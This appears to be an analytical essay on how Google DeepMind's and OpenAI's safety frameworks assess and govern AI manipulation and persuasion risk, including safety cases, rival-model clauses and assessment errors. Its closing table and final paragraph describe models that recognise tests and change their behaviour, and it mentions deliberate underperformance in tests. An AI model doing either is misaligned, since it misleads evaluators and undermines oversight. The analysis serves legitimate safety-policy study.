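If a model reaches the level, Google develops safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case. A convincing safety case for manipulation might draw on a test in which skilled testers pose as a fraud gang for several weeks. It would report how many conversations the testers completed before losing their accounts, and show that the remaining harm falls well below a stated severity bar. An internal governance body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, what rival models can do, and how often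 people have attempted similar misuse.

In the post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher criticises this last step. The framework doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree, and it involves outside experts only "as needed".

If a misuse assessment finds that no level has been reached, Google DeepMind treats the risk as acceptable and the process ends. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) seems to follow this rule. It includes a manipulation assessment with independent outside testing, but its section on misuse safeguards describes tests only for cyber attacks and weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the report's summary, which lists cyber, biological and stealth thresholds that the model may be approaching, but no manipulation threshold.

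Updates to a released model get a full assessment only if the company finds a material increase in capability. It judges this by features such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It could therefore miss an increase in manipulative ability like the one that extra training gave the small Llama model in the British political experiments. That training didn't make the model larger and was unlikely to raise its scores in mathematics.

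### When other models can do the same

When deciding whether to release a model, Google DeepMind may treat the availability of similar models with few safeguards as a reason to accept the risk. This is often sensible, because withholding Gemini from a gang protects nobody if the gang can already use an equally persuasive model that never refuses.

The objection is that every developer can then use the other developers' models to excuse its own. Suppose five equally manipulative models together allow $1 billion of extra fraud a year, and gangs can switch between them freely. Each developer can truthfully claim that its own model adds no harm, because withdrawing that model alone would prevent no fraud, even though withdrawing all five would prevent the whole $1 billion.

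The wording of Google's clause limits this somewhat. Its example is a rival model that has reached the same capability level with less effective safeguards, so the developer with the worst safeguards couldn't use the clause. Based on FAR.AI's results, OpenAI and Anthropic could have cited Gemini 3 Pro, but Google couldn't have cited either company's models. Once somebody releases an equally capable model for anyone to download, however, every other developer can cite that model.

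OpenAI has a similar clause with stricter conditions. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it announces the change, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. For biological weapons, it also compares its models with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, according to the extracts collected by METR.

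Outside evaluators can avoid the problem by estimating both how much harm would be prevented if this developer alone withdrew its model and how much would be prevented if all developers withdrew theirs. The first estimate helps a company decide what to do by itself, while the second is more useful to a government that can regulate all developers. Google DeepMind accepts that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt them. That is a good argument for regulation, but it gives the company little reason to lower its own standards first.

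### The missing tier and the security level

Manipulation has no Tracked Capability Level, the lower tier for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google DeepMind says it may add such levels for more risks as its analysis of threats develops.

This gap matters because the best-supported estimate falls in it. If Google's unpublished bar is close to OpenAI's, a model that adds $2 billion a year in fraud would not reach the manipulation threshold, and the framework itself would require no safeguards against it. An alert threshold can't replace a lower tier, because it gives warning of future severe harm and doesn't address lesser harm that is already happening. A lower tier would probably be more useful for manipulation than for weapons, because fraud losses can grow gradually from trivial to severe.

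Google DeepMind recommends the same security against theft for manipulation as for weapons and cyber attacks, Security Level 2+, but recommends levels 3 and 4 for automated AI research. It gives two reasons for not going higher for manipulation, that the harm is slower and that social defences exist, but both have weaknesses.

Most of the estimates involve slower harm, except those for bank panics and fraudulent payments. But slower harm is a weaker reason for light security than for light safeguards. If safeguards fail on Google's own service, Google can close accounts and retrain the model. Once thieves have a copy, Google can do neither, so slow harm may continue for years.

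Social defences have a mixed record. Banks freeze only a small share of the money lost to fraud, and a patient may give up treatment without anyone noticing. But journalists and rival campaigns can answer political claims.

The recommended level is still defensible, mainly because a stolen model may add little to the persuasive models that gangs can already download. Google DeepMind mentions the availability of similar models only as a general reason for adjusting its security levels. The argument that a stolen model adds little would no longer hold if a new model were much better at manipulation than anything people can download.

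### OpenAI's contrary choice

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk. The company said at the time that it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025), so a high rating for persuasion could have stopped a release. OpenAI removed the category in the version of 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will handle persuasion in other ways, including the Model Spec (its document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

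OpenAI's reason is that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria for severe harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The danger from AI persuasion is plausible, and researchers can measure it, though mostly at low stakes. Its novelty is arguable because fraud and propaganda are old, but a machine that can befriend thousands of people at once is new. Severity is the larger problem because the estimates for fraud and health fall well short of OpenAI's definition. The decision therefore follows fairly naturally from OpenAI's high bar, though it would be hard to defend if the bar were $1 billion.

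According to Fortune, some safety experts praised the update's clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejects the argument for removing persuasion. He accepts that society has to deal with part of the problem but denies that this excuses OpenAI. He also notes that the old framework's highest level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

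A model like that would surely meet all five criteria, since it could persuade soldiers or bank directors as easily as pensioners. OpenAI can reasonably believe that no such model exists yet. But *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticizes OpenAI for also leaving persuasion out of its Research Categories, a list of possible future dangers that includes nuclear risks and models that deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI's framework therefore gives no level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would reconsider.

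OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical dangers, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement, but still not persuasion. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, and the new version could include persuasion again.

Having a threshold doesn't guarantee better safeguards. In FAR.AI's tests, OpenAI's model refused nearly all requests for plainly harmful persuasion, while Google's, released two months after the company introduced its manipulation threshold, complied with nearly all of them. When Axios asked what Google was doing to limit the danger, a Google representative pointed to tracking and new evaluations (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). These are useful, but they can't prevent someone from using a model for fraud.

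### How an assessment goes wrong

Some errors make a model look safer than it is, and others can make it look either safer or more dangerous. Most leave signs that an outside reader can look for.

| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The experiment is too small | Wide error bars, and a verdict of "no significant difference" beside a large average difference |
| The testers try too few instructions | Outsiders get larger effects from the same model |
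| The model refuses, and the evaluators record weak ability | No results for a version with its refusals trained away |
| The model recognises the test | Its reasoning mentions a test, or its behaviour changes when the testers remove clues |
| The tested version differs from the released one | Results change between versions or reasoning settings |
| The evaluator picks the severity bar after seeing the results | No figure published before the test |
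| The evaluator mixes baselines | The threshold verdict relies on what rival models can do |
| The contexts are the wrong ones | Reported incidents come from contexts nobody tested |

Kowal and colleagues accuse Google of the first error. They note that the average odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, though some error bars covered almost the whole chart, and they conclude that the newer model is most likely better at persuasion. Error bars that wide are also compatible with no improvement, so the result doesn't support their conclusion, but it doesn't offer much reassurance either. A larger experiment would show fairly cheaply whether the newer model is more persuasive.

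Models' ability to recognize tests is becoming a bigger problem. thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware than its predecessors that it is being evaluated, and that evidence conflicts on how much this affects the results. In a manipulation experiment, this awareness could bias the result in either direction. A model that suspects a test might avoid pressure and deceit to look well behaved, or use them more freely because it assumes nobody will lose their savings.
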